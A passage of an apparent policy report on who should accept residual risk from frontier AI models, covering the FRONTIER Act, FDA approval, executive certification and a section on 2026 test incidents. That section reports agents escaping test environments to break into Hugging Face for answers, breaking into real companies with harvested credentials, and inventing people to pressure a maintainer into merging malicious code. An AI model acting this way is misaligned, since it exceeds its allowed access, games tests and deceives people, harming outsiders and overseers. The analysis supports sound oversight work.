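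Suppose an attack using the virology model would kill 10,000 people. At a 0.12 percent annual chance, the expected toll is 12 deaths a year, and at 0.6 percent it is 60. If vaccine research with the model were expected to save 30 lives a year, the safeguards would be adequate on the lower estimate and inadequate on the higher one. The bill provides no method for comparing deaths with other benefits, such as cheaper software, which would make up a large part of the total benefit of most models.

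Under the bill, private firms licensed by the Commerce Department, called independent verification organizations, would make the first outside judgment. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. The verifier would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so that management couldn't soften the findings before officials saw them. The company would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would then have a week to give a signed opinion on whether the response was adequate.

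The verifier's lead partner must also certify that the report is accurate and complete and that the firm has no conflicts of interest. A separate auditor signs an annual report on whether the company follows its framework. The bill doesn't require a signature from the executive who accepts the risk, so these documents might not show who made the decision. The annual audit must still examine whether the company has named senior people to carry out the framework and given them enough power, which could expose an arrangement like xAI's, whose framework names nobody.

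If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could suspend or restrict the model with or without a referral, but a bad report wouldn't automatically stop a release. An order could cover public release, further training or internal use. It could also be narrow, such as blocking virology answers for everyone except verified researchers. The secretary would have to consult the department's under secretary for AI security but wouldn't need that official's agreement.

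The process would work roughly as follows:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. In an urgent case the order can come first.
2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must then decide within 30 days whether the evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the secretary replaces it with a final order.
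4. A final order lasts 90 days. To renew it, the secretary has to make a new finding based on the current facts.

The company could challenge a final order in federal court, where a judge could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Before then, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional claims. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully directed the violation could go to prison for up to 10 years.

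The definitions make the emergency power broader than the word "imminent" suggests. An imminent catastrophic risk is one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk is any "foreseeable and material" risk of certain kinds of disaster. A secretary could leave the virology model alone if they considered its risk of 0.12 percent a year immaterial. If they considered it material, they could suspend the model even if its benefits outweighed the risk, because the emergency power doesn't require weighing benefits.

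This is a fairly strong veto, since it can apply to a model before its release. But a developer doesn't have to ask permission to release a model, and may publish its report on the model's risks on launch day. In return for federal oversight, the bill would largely stop states from imposing their own disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers, which would displace much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

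### Other proposals in Congress

A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would require AI companies to build in a "kill switch" and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order couldn't disable weights that people had already downloaded.

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed giving the government a broader power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would let the government block the release of certain advanced models and let the company appeal to a federal court. Developers would also have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported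 that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and the talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

Members of Congress are still pursuing the idea. In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released principles that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). In November Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published an outline for another bipartisan bill.

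| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What an official can do about a release |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Object in court if the risk is unreasonable |
| SB 53 | In force | Receive information; penalize false statements and broken rules |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Replaced by the amended version | Object in court if the risk is unreasonable |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Receive information; penalize violations |
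| June 2026 executive order | In effect, but voluntary | Test the model and advise |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Not enacted | Test the model; stop a developer that won't cooperate |
| FRONTIER Act | Not enacted | Object by suspending or restricting the model |
| Lieu's bill | Not enacted | Order a shutdown in an emergency |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Stalled, with no published text | Object by blocking certain models |

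Under most of these measures, a release goes ahead if the official does nothing. The Senate draft is too vague to be sure about, but none of the others makes an official accept the residual risk on the public's behalf.

### How a drug regulator accepts a risk

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does make that kind of decision. A company can't sell a new drug until the agency finds that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks for a particular use. Approved drugs often have dangerous side effects, so the agency routinely accepts residual risk.

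One example is natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis that cuts relapses by about two thirds. The FDA approved it in November 2004, but its makers suspended sales three months later because some patients had developed a rare, often fatal brain infection. Investigators found three cases among roughly 3,000 trial patients, a risk of about one in 1,000 over a year and a half of treatment. In June 2006 the FDA allowed the drug back on the market, but only for patients who enrolled in a program that explained the danger and monitored them for signs of infection.

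The FDA could weigh a stated risk against a measured benefit for a specific group of patients. A risk of one in 1,000 was tolerable for people with a disabling disease but would have been far too high for people with headaches. The FDA also added safeguards and made a new decision when the evidence changed.

An AI regulator could copy the practice of approving particular uses. It might approve the virology model's answers for verified researchers, who get most of the benefit, but not for anyone else. Estimating the risk would be much harder than for a drug. A trial of 3,000 patients can reveal a side effect that affects one in 1,000, but no trial can measure a 0.12 percent annual chance that someone will carry out a biological attack. Another difference is that natalizumab patients could decline the drug, and those who took it stood to benefit.

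### The case for public approval

A government official who refuses to approve a model doesn't lose revenue. In 1960 a drug company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States, and the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly asked for better evidence of its safety despite pressure from the company. In late 1961 doctors in Europe and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children. Unlike Morton Thiokol's managers, who could overrule their own engineers, the drug company couldn't overrule Kelsey.

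A regulator can also deal with risks that no single company controls. If five developers each release a model with a 0.12 percent annual chance of causing an attack, the public faces a total annual risk of about 0.6 percent, yet each company could honestly report that its own risk was small. Only someone with authority over all five could limit the total and decide how to divide it. A common limit would also weaken the argument that a careful company must loosen its safeguards because its competitors have, at least when those competitors sell in the same country.

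The third argument is that an elected government has a mandate to accept risk on the public's behalf, and a chief executive does not. The government already decides how much danger the public should accept from aircraft, medicines and power plants, and voters can remove it if they dislike the results. People who disagree with its decision therefore have a reason to accept it that they would not have if a company decided, even though officials may not judge the risk better.

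### The case against

The regulator might lack the expertise it needs. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates its under secretary in a single line of the definitions, although this official would write rules for frameworks, license the verifiers and decide which changes to a model count as substantial. The office would have to compete with AI companies for staff. Regulators that lack expertise tend to borrow it from the companies they oversee. Before two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the plane and had not fully understood its new flight-control software.

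A regulator that relies on the industry's experts or money can come to serve the companies it oversees, a problem known as capture. Company fees pay for more than half of the FDA's drug program, and under the FRONTIER Act developers would choose their own verifiers. To counter this, the bill would let the government revoke a verifier's license if models it passed turn out to be inadequately protected, but a verifier could lose clients long before it lost its license.

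Delay could be more damaging for AI than for drugs. The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs about ten months after accepting an application. If a developer produces a major model every 110 days, it would have two newer ones ready before such a review ended. Nobody can use a drug while it awaits approval, but an AI company could keep using an unreleased model internally, which carries some of the greatest risks. Requiring approval only for public releases would then delay the benefits without removing those risks.

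Officials also have reason to be too cautious. A regulator who approves a model that contributes to an attack may have to explain the decision to Congress, while few people will notice if a vaccine arrives a year late because a model that could have sped up its development was waiting for approval. Companies, too, can avoid blame when something goes wrong by pointing to the government's approval. Federal approval of some medical devices already blocks certain lawsuits against their makers.

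Finally, the secretary of commerce might misuse this power. The president can fire the secretary, who is also responsible for promoting American business, so a secretary could spare a favored company or punish a critic of the administration. The FRONTIER Act would make this harder by requiring written findings, setting expiry dates and allowing court review. It would also forbid any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this process.

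These objections are stronger against requiring approval for every model than against requiring it only for the few each year that their developers rate as most dangerous.

The FDA already varies its role in this way. A company that wants to begin testing a new drug on people sends the agency its plans and may start after 30 days unless the agency orders a hold. To sell the drug, it needs the agency's approval. An AI law could likewise let a developer give a dangerous model to a few hundred vetted users unless the regulator objected within 30 days, but require approval before the developer opened it to the public or published its weights. A slow regulator would then delay only the releases that expose the most people or that nobody can undo.

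## Do executives behave differently when they must sign?

Making an executive sign for each release and answer personally for what the signature covers would be cheaper than government approval. SB 1047 would have tested a version of this by requiring a signed annual statement, but the governor vetoed the bill, so there is no direct evidence from AI companies. The best evidence comes from accounting, banking and psychology experiments, and it gives little support to the idea that a signature alone changes behavior. American companies' accounts improved after their executives had to certify them, but several other reforms started at the same time, and the clearest benefits came from outside audits.

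### What American executives certify

In June 2002, two days after the phone company WorldCom admitted to misreporting $3.8 billion in expenses, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of large companies either to swear that their companies' recent reports were accurate or to explain under oath why they couldn't. The next day, the SEC (2002) published a list of the 945 companies covered, each with more than $1.2 billion in annual revenue.

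A month later the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made certification permanent and extended it to all public companies. Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, a review of more than 120 studies of the Act, describe what the two officers must certify under section 302:

- The company's reports contain no material misstatements or omissions.
- The officers have evaluated the systems that are supposed to bring important information to them.
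- They have told the board's audit committee about any serious weaknesses in those systems.

A separate provision in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* sets the criminal penalties. It requires both officers to certify that each financial report "fairly presents, in all material respects" the company's condition. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet that standard faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the officer does so "willfully", the maximum is 20 years and $5 million, though the provision doesn't define how "willfully" differs from "knowing".

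The criminal provision requires knowledge, so an officer who signs without reading the report hasn't necessarily committed this crime, which could encourage officers to stay ignorant. Section 302 partly addresses this by also requiring officers to certify that they have looked at how information reaches them.

An executive who signs either certification attests that something is true but does not accept a risk. For example, a chief executive can truthfully certify the accounts of a company that is about to go bankrupt because of a reckless bet.

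### Did investors believe the signatures?

If a sworn statement makes a company's accounts more believable, its share price should rise when the company files it. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, tested this on the 688 companies with a deadline of August 14, 2002. They found no unusual price movement when companies certified, and none the day after the deadline for companies that hadn't. Haslem's explanation, quoted in Yeager (2007), *FSU researcher*, was that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad". This is plausible because the few companies that didn't certify were already bankrupt or known to have accounting problems.

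*Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2005) did find a reaction among 40 banking companies covered by the order. Their shares gained about 0.85 to 1 percent more than expected from the market's movements, counting both the day each bank certified and the day the first two did. The 25 next-largest banking companies, which the order didn't cover, showed no such gain on those days. Hirtle argues that the chief executive's oath gave outsiders useful information because they find it hard to judge what a bank's loans and trading positions are worth. The gains were larger at banks whose business was harder to assess.

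*CEO's/ CFO's swearing by the numbers* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2006) found gains among certifying companies in general, and larger gains at companies that were under investigation or had used Arthur Andersen, Enron's disgraced auditor.

The disagreement is partly about method. *Proposed Rule* (Griffin, 2003), a letter to the SEC, enclosed a study by Griffin and David Lont. They measured how much prices moved in either direction and found larger movements than usual around certification, which they attributed to uncertainty about what the new rules would cost. They also criticized Bhattacharya and colleagues for including the certification days in their baseline for a normal day, which makes unusual days harder to detect. Coates and Srinivasan conclude that the methods differ too much to reconcile the results.

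Perhaps the oath reassured investors about companies they found hard to judge and added little to what they knew about the rest. That would be moderately encouraging for AI, since outsiders can hardly check a developer's risk assessment either. But share prices reflect only what investors learned. The 2002 order mostly covered reports that companies had already filed, so it couldn't change how executives had prepared them. Later financial reports are better evidence of whether executives behave differently when they must sign.

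### Cleaner accounts and real cuts

Suppose a company will miss its profit target by $5 million. It could set aside $5 million less for customers who won't pay their bills, which is an accounting estimate that an auditor might challenge. Or it could cancel $5 million of research. Canceling research may do the company more harm, but the accounts stay accurate and the chief executive can safely certify them.

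*Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2007) examines both methods of manipulating earnings at 8,157 companies between 1987 and 2005. Manipulation through accounting estimates rose until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed in 2002, then fell significantly. Manipulation through real business decisions had been falling before the Act and rose after it. The researchers think companies switched to methods that cost shareholders more but are harder to detect. They cite a survey in which 80 percent of participants said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target.

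The switch is less certain than it first appeared. *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?* (Pincus, Wu and Hwang, 2020) repeated the analysis with different samples and definitions. It supported many of the original conclusions, but the trends depended on some of these choices. It also found that companies traded one method for the other less after the Act than before it.

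Even so, an AI law should anticipate this kind of response. If an executive had to sign only for public releases, a company could run the virology model internally for longer, or call the first month of a launch a test. If the signature covered a list of 400 safety tests, the company could drop the tests it expected to fail from next year's list. In either case, the risk could go up even though every signed statement was true.

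Pay may matter as much as signatures. Cohen and colleagues found that manipulation through estimates was especially high in 2000 and 2001, and linked this to pay in shares and options. Leaders of AI companies that are about to go public have a similar reason to prefer good news.

### What else changed in 2002

Besides requiring signatures, the Act created a new regulator for auditors, gave boards' audit committees control over hiring auditors, and made companies pay for outside audits of their internal controls. Stock exchanges tightened their own rules in the same period, and prosecutors were putting well-known executives on trial. An executive who became more careful in 2003 could have been reacting to any of these.

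Researchers also lacked a comparison group, because the Act applied to nearly every large public company at once. Coates and Srinivasan conclude that financial reporting seems to have improved, but that the evidence that the Act caused this is weak. Cohen and colleagues also do not credit the Act alone.

The audits of internal controls are easier to study, because companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands didn't need them. Coates and Srinivasan describe a study by Peter Iliev that compared companies just above and just below that threshold. Those above it reported earnings more conservatively. Executives on both sides had to sign, so the difference can't come from the signature. This suggests that outside checks of a company's systems improve its accounts, even when the chief executive is already personally liable.

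Legal requirements can also protect the people they were supposed to hold responsible. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore (2022), in *The Certification Effect of New Legislation*, studied 410 companies that had to correct their published earnings. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies exempt from its control audits became 45 percent more likely to replace their chief executives following a correction, while companies that had to comply with the whole Act became 26 percent less likely to do so. They argue that full compliance made a company look respectable, so its board felt less pressure to act. After an attack, an AI company's board could similarly defend its chief executive by pointing out that they had met every certification requirement.

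*Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies whose executives chose to certify their accounts were less likely to inflate their earnings. Signing may not have caused this, since honest executives have less to lose by signing. If an AI developer volunteered to have its chief executive sign for each release, the public might learn something about the developer without its models becoming any safer.

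Critics also feared that the Act would make executives too cautious. Two studies found that American companies invested less or took fewer risks after 2002 than companies in Britain or Canada. But according to Coates and Srinivasan, later work found that the decline in investment began by 1999, and that small companies exempt from the control audits cut back just as much. These findings therefore don't establish that the Act made executives more cautious, though it may have had that effect on some.

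### Richard Scrushy's acquittal

Harsh penalties are useful only if prosecutors can prove what the signer knew. Richard Scrushy, the founder of HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Act. His company, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, had overstated its earnings by $2.7 billion. Fifteen former executives pleaded guilty, and five former finance chiefs testified against him, according to PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy found not guilty on all 36 charges*. The jury acquitted him on all 36 charges in June 2005, after 21 days of deliberation.

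Lawyers disagreed about what the acquittal meant for the Act. In the Los Angeles Times' *Hometown Victory for Scrushy* (2005), the defense lawyer Charna Sherman said it clearly showed that the law was weaker than Congress had intended. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, pointed out that only one of the 36 counts concerned certification, and thought a jury in another city would have convicted Scrushy quickly. A jury that didn't believe he had taken part in the fraud was also unlikely to find that he had knowingly certified false accounts.

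Coffee is probably right that we can learn little about the law from one local jury. The case still shows how a chief executive can sign and then claim ignorance, even when five finance chiefs say otherwise. But in a 2009 civil case, which required less proof than the criminal trial, an Alabama judge held Scrushy responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

An AI company could have its chief executive initial the page that gives both estimates of the virology model's risk. His initials would show that he had seen the higher estimate, without the need for witnesses, and make it harder for him to claim ignorance.

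### Britain's duty to take reasonable steps

Britain's rules for bankers are closer to what an AI law would need, because they cover how managers run a business as well as what they report. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame because responsibility was widely shared. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, regulators approve the people who hold a bank's top jobs, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. When something goes wrong, the regulator can look up whose job it was. Written statements like these would improve on AI frameworks that refer only to "senior leadership".

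A senior manager must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the bank follows the rules. Legislators first planned to presume managers responsible for a breach unless they could show that they had taken such steps. Legislators dropped this plan before the regime started, so the regulator has to prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps.

This standard suits uncertain decisions better than certification does, because managers can be at fault for ignoring obvious warnings but have a defense if they investigated properly and were unlucky. In Britain, a senior manager can also go to prison for up to seven years for a decision that causes a bank to fail, if the manager knew of that risk and behaved far below the standard expected. The offense comes close to punishing someone for accepting an unreasonable risk, but it applies only after a bank has failed, and prosecutors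 don't appear to have used it.

The evidence that the regime works is mostly opinion. When the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, evaluated the regime in 2020, more than nine in ten of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved individual behavior. Banks have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules are working, and the evaluation had no comparison group. Still, managers who thought the regime was useless paperwork had a chance to complain, and few did.

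Public penalties have been rare. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The small number of cases could mean that managers have become careful, or that carelessness is hard to prove. In July 2025 the government proposed simplifying the regime to halve its burden on firms, partly by requiring fewer advance approvals. The proposals kept the principle that a named manager answers for each area, which suggests the government objected more to the paperwork than to personal responsibility.

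### A failed migration at TSB

In the British case most like the release of an AI model, the bank TSB moved its customers' data to a new platform in April 2018. The data arrived safely but the platform failed at once, according to Financial Reporter's *PRA fines former TSB CIO under SMCR rules over IT failures*. The problems affected 5.2 million customers, and TSB paid £32.7 million in compensation, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*. Some customers waited more than six months for normal service.

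Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for the bank's relationship with the supplier that built and ran the platform. The supplier belonged to the same Spanish banking group as TSB. City A.M.'s *TSB Bank’s ex-chief information officer fined more than £80,000 over IT debacle* reported the regulator's finding that he had not made sure TSB itself "obtained sufficient assurance from the third party" before going ahead. A review by the law firm Slaughter and May had also found that performance tests covered only one of the platform's two data centers.

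An AI executive can easily end up in Abarca's position. Suppose that a week before launch, the team building the virology model's classifier writes that it expects the classifier to be ready. An executive who treats that prediction as a test result has not taken reasonable steps. The executive should ask what the team has tested, what it hasn't, and whether anyone outside the team has checked.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) reduced Abarca's penalty by 30 percent, from £116,600 to £81,620, because he agreed to settle. He paid it five years after the failure. TSB had already paid £48.65 million, about 600 times as much. The notice covers his conduct from March 7, 2016, the day the regime began, to the weekend of the migration. Personal responsibility therefore didn't prevent this failure, though nobody can count how many bad migrations other managers postponed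 because they were personally responsible.

The case was easier than an AI case would be, for two reasons. TSB's customers noticed within hours that they couldn't use their accounts, whereas Anthropic's biological-weapon filters were off for eleven months before the company found out. The regulator could also judge Abarca by existing rules on how banks must supervise suppliers. An AI regulator would first need to decide what counts as reasonable steps, and the EU's Code of Practice would be a sensible place to start.

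### Honesty oaths in experiments

Experiments can test the effect of a signature separately from everything that usually comes with it. The best-known result turned out to be false. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman published *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient*, which reported that people were more honest if they signed a form before filling it in rather than after. In its largest test, car insurance customers who signed first reported driving about 10 percent more miles than those who signed last, which would raise their premiums. Some government agencies changed their forms as a result.

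Ariane Kristal and colleagues, including all five original authors, then tried to repeat the finding in *Signing at the Beginning versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty* (2020). They ran five related experiments with 4,559 people and a direct replication with 1,235, and signing first made no difference. The next year three other researchers showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data in the 2012 paper, and the journal retracted it.

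The failed replication concerns only where people sign. A later experiment found that promising to be honest can increase honesty. In *Effectiveness of Ex Ante Honesty Oaths in Reducing Dishonesty Depends on Content*, Janis Zickfeld and colleagues had 21,506 people in Britain and the United States play a game in which they could keep more money by underreporting their income for tax. Some first took one of 21 oaths, and others took none. Ten oaths significantly increased honest reporting, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved tax evasion. The other eleven had no clear effect, and experts couldn't predict which would work best.

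This is good evidence that the right words can make some people more honest when the stakes are small. But the players knew their true income and only had to decide whether to lie about it. An executive who believes the virology model's risk is 0.12 percent can honestly swear to that figure and be wrong by a factor of five. An oath can discourage the executive from hiding the 0.6 percent estimate, but it doesn't help anyone work out which estimate is right.

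### Answering for the process or the outcome

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's review of research on accountability, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), found that people were most self-critical when they knew before forming an opinion that they would have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they didn't know. It also helped if the audience cared about how they reached the decision and not only how it turned out. People who learned that they would have to justify themselves only after committing to a position tended to look for reasons they had been right.

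At an AI company, the worst time to require a signature would therefore be just before a launch. It would be better to tell the chief executive at the start of testing that he will have to explain his decision to someone who has read the evidence and has no stake in the launch, such as an outside auditor.

Judging people by outcomes can work well if there are enough outcomes to judge. Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Those who answered for their accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time, but the second group was better at sharing useful knowledge.

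The forecasters could learn from many questions with known answers, but an executive who accepts a catastrophic risk rarely finds out whether the estimate was right. If the virology model's true risk is 0.6 percent a year, there is a 97 percent chance that no attack will happen in five years. An executive who had signed for 0.12 percent would then look right, whether or not they had read the report. A regulator therefore has little choice but to judge catastrophic risk decisions by how they were made. It could still score executives on smaller predictions that can be checked within months, such as how many disguised requests will get past the classifier or how long it will take outsiders to find a way around it.

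### What an AI executive could usefully sign

Punishing executives only when a disaster happens would affect them very unevenly. Suppose a chief executive owns $2 billion of the company's shares, and launching the virology model on time would raise their value by 1 percent, or $20 million. If he would be fined $50 million after an attack, and the chance of an attack is 0.6 percent a year, his expected fine is only $300,000 a year. If he cared only about money, he would launch. A salaried safety officer with no shares would gain nothing from the launch and could lose everything if an attack happened. She might refuse to sign even if the model's benefits far outweighed its risks.

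A penalty for careless preparation would work better on both of them. If auditors had a 50% chance of discovering that the chief executive hadn't read the safeguards report, a $1 million fine would cost him $500,000 on average. That is more than the expected cost of the attack, and he could avoid the fine by spending an afternoon reading the report. The safety officer could sign without fear of ruin, as long as she had done her job properly and recorded her doubts.

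The law should therefore treat the factual part of a sign-off differently from the decision. The executive could certify that he had read the full report, that it included the highest estimate any of the testers defended, and that the company had finished the tests it listed or named the ones it hadn't. Investigators could check each of these statements, so a serious penalty for lying would be fair. In a separate sentence, he would accept the stated risk on the company's behalf and give his reasons. A regulator could judge whether those reasons were reasonable given what he knew, without treating an attack as proof that they were unreasonable.

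The SEC's 2002 order also required any officer who couldn't swear to the accounts to explain why under oath. This requirement is worth copying for AI executives. An executive who could file a statement that "the testing team and I disagree about the classifier, and I can't certify that it works" would have an honest alternative to signing anyway or quietly delegating the job. Such a statement would probably be more informative than many routine signatures.

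Excess paperwork is harder to prevent. An executive who fears blame may ask every manager below him to sign a certificate too. This can help, because an engineer who has to sign may finally mention that the classifier misses veterinary questions. But it can also bury that warning in hundreds of pages and let everyone who signed say they relied on someone else. One remedy is to limit the executive's statement to two pages and require it to quote the most serious objection raised.

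Even a careful executive can attest only to what he has been told, so a government should require someone outside the company to check the safeguards directly before it relies much on signatures.

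## Risks that fall on people who never accepted them

Between April and July 2026, AI models under test attacked the computer systems of organizations that had no part in the tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) were testing how well the models could hack, which developers need to know before they can release a model safely. None of them had asked for the victims' consent, and some victims didn't find out about the attacks for months.

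### The tests that reached outsiders

OpenAI's test did the most damage. In July, agents taking an internal hacking test escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do (OpenAI, 2026). According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They also got into five customer datasets (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026) and four accounts on other services.

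Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved and told Hugging Face, nine days after the agents had first broken into the servers. It told the public on July 21.

OpenAI authorized the test on its own. In its technical report, OpenAI says the controls on the test environment "balanced security and utility" as the company understood the threat at the time. That was a judgment about how much risk to accept, and part of the risk fell on Hugging Face. OpenAI had also missed an earlier warning, when agents in training runs used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials in May.

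OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review found that Claude had broken into real systems in six of them, affecting three organizations. Anthropic had authorized attacks on made-up targets in an environment run by an outside firm, Irregular. Neither company realized that the environment was connected to the internet, and Claude was told in its instructions that it wasn't.

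In one case, a made-up target had the same name as a real company, and Claude got into a database containing several hundred rows of that company's data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Claude hadn't known the company existed, but it used credentials it collected there to get further into the company's systems.

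Anthropic found all three cases by July 24, tried to notify the organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two organizations it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything, and it was still trying to reach the third. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, pointed out that the earliest case had gone undetected for about three months. He complained that Anthropic hadn't fully explained its rules on when to tell the people affected. Other developers had used the same environment. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that one of its models had broken into a real website during an Irregular test, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* called for the field to discuss standards for internet access.

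AISI, part of the British government, had connected its test to the internet so that agents could download tools, but it had authorized them to attack only a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs the agents took action against real people or organizations. In the most serious attempt, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused.

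AISI discovered this on July 28 and stopped the tests within about an hour. It told OpenAI, whose model took two of the 19 actions, on August 3. It also told GitHub, where the agent had approached the maintainer, before publishing its account on August 4, and worked with GitHub to notify the users the agent had contacted. AISI acknowledged that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models became more capable.

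The harm was limited in all these cases, and the testers have since become more careful. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defense. Anthropic now asks outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards to block internet access by default, confirm before each test that it is blocked, and monitor the models as they work. These changes are sensible, but the testers still decide how much risk other people will face.

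### Why a developer would accept too much risk

A company can be careful and still accept more risk than is good for everyone else, because it doesn't pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose releasing a model is worth $500 million to its developer and carries a 0.1 percent chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion in harm. The developer has $50 billion in assets, so that is the most it could pay. Its expected payment is $50 million, while the expected harm to society as a whole is $1 billion.

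These numbers are invented, and they leave out the benefits to users. If users would gain $800 million more than they pay for the model, the release becomes worthwhile for society:

| | For the developer | For society, ignoring users' gains | For society, including users' gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the release | $500 million | $500 million | $1.3 billion |
| Expected loss | $50 million | $1 billion | $1 billion |
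| Balance | $450 million gain | $500 million loss | $300 million gain |
| Highest chance of disaster at which the release is worthwhile | 1 percent | 0.05 percent | 0.13 percent |

In the last column, the developer and society both gain from releasing the model. If the chance of disaster were 0.5 percent, the developer would still gain, but society would have an expected net loss of $3.7 billion.

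The developer also has too little reason to improve its safeguards. If a better classifier cost $100 million and halved the chance of disaster, it would save society $500 million on average but the developer only $25 million, so a developer that cared only about money wouldn't buy it.

Real developers have other reasons to be careful. Their staff and their families would suffer in a pandemic too, and a company can lose customers over a scandal long before a court makes it pay damages. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down work in 2026, somewhat to their own disadvantage. The example shows only that profit pushes developers toward accepting too much risk, so outsiders need a better reason to trust a developer's decision to accept a risk than its willingness to do so.

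### Asking the people at risk

The simplest justification for exposing someone to a risk is that they agreed to it. NASA's astronauts formally consent to the dangers of a flight, and security firms normally get a company's written permission before they try to break into its computers. OpenAI would have needed Hugging Face's permission to test its agents on Hugging Face's servers, but it didn't expect the agents to reach those servers. Anthropic couldn't have asked for permission from the security company that scanned Claude's package, because nobody knew that company would be involved.

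The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson discusses this difficulty in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006). A surgeon knows which patient to ask, but an engineer often can't tell exactly whom a project will affect. Consent also gives each person a veto, which works for an operation on one patient but not for a risk that millions share. If only one person in a billion refused to accept the virology model's 0.12 percent annual chance of an attack, eight people worldwide would object, and the company could not release the model. The same rule would prohibit driving, since every driver endangers pedestrians who haven't agreed to the risk.

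Refusing a release can also harm people without their consent. If the virology model would have sped up a vaccine, some of the patients who die waiting for it never agreed to the delay.

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Hansson starts from the principle that everyone has a right not to have others put them at risk. But he argues that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving could meet this standard, because drivers endanger one another but almost everyone gains from cars, delivery trucks and ambulances.

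It is harder to say whether frontier AI benefits everyone it puts at risk. Hugging Face makes its money from AI, and after the intrusion OpenAI gave it special access to models that could help it defend itself. A farmer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot would face the same engineered pandemic as everyone else, but she currently gets much less in return. The developer would have to show that she benefits on balance, perhaps because its model helps produce a malaria vaccine that reaches her village. The risk is also one-sided, because she can't endanger the developer.

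Hansson's standard is more practical than universal consent, and it draws attention to the people who get the worst deal. But someone still has to judge whether the system is equitable. If the developer makes that judgment, the farmer has to trust a company that profits from finding the system equitable.

### Adding up benefits and harms

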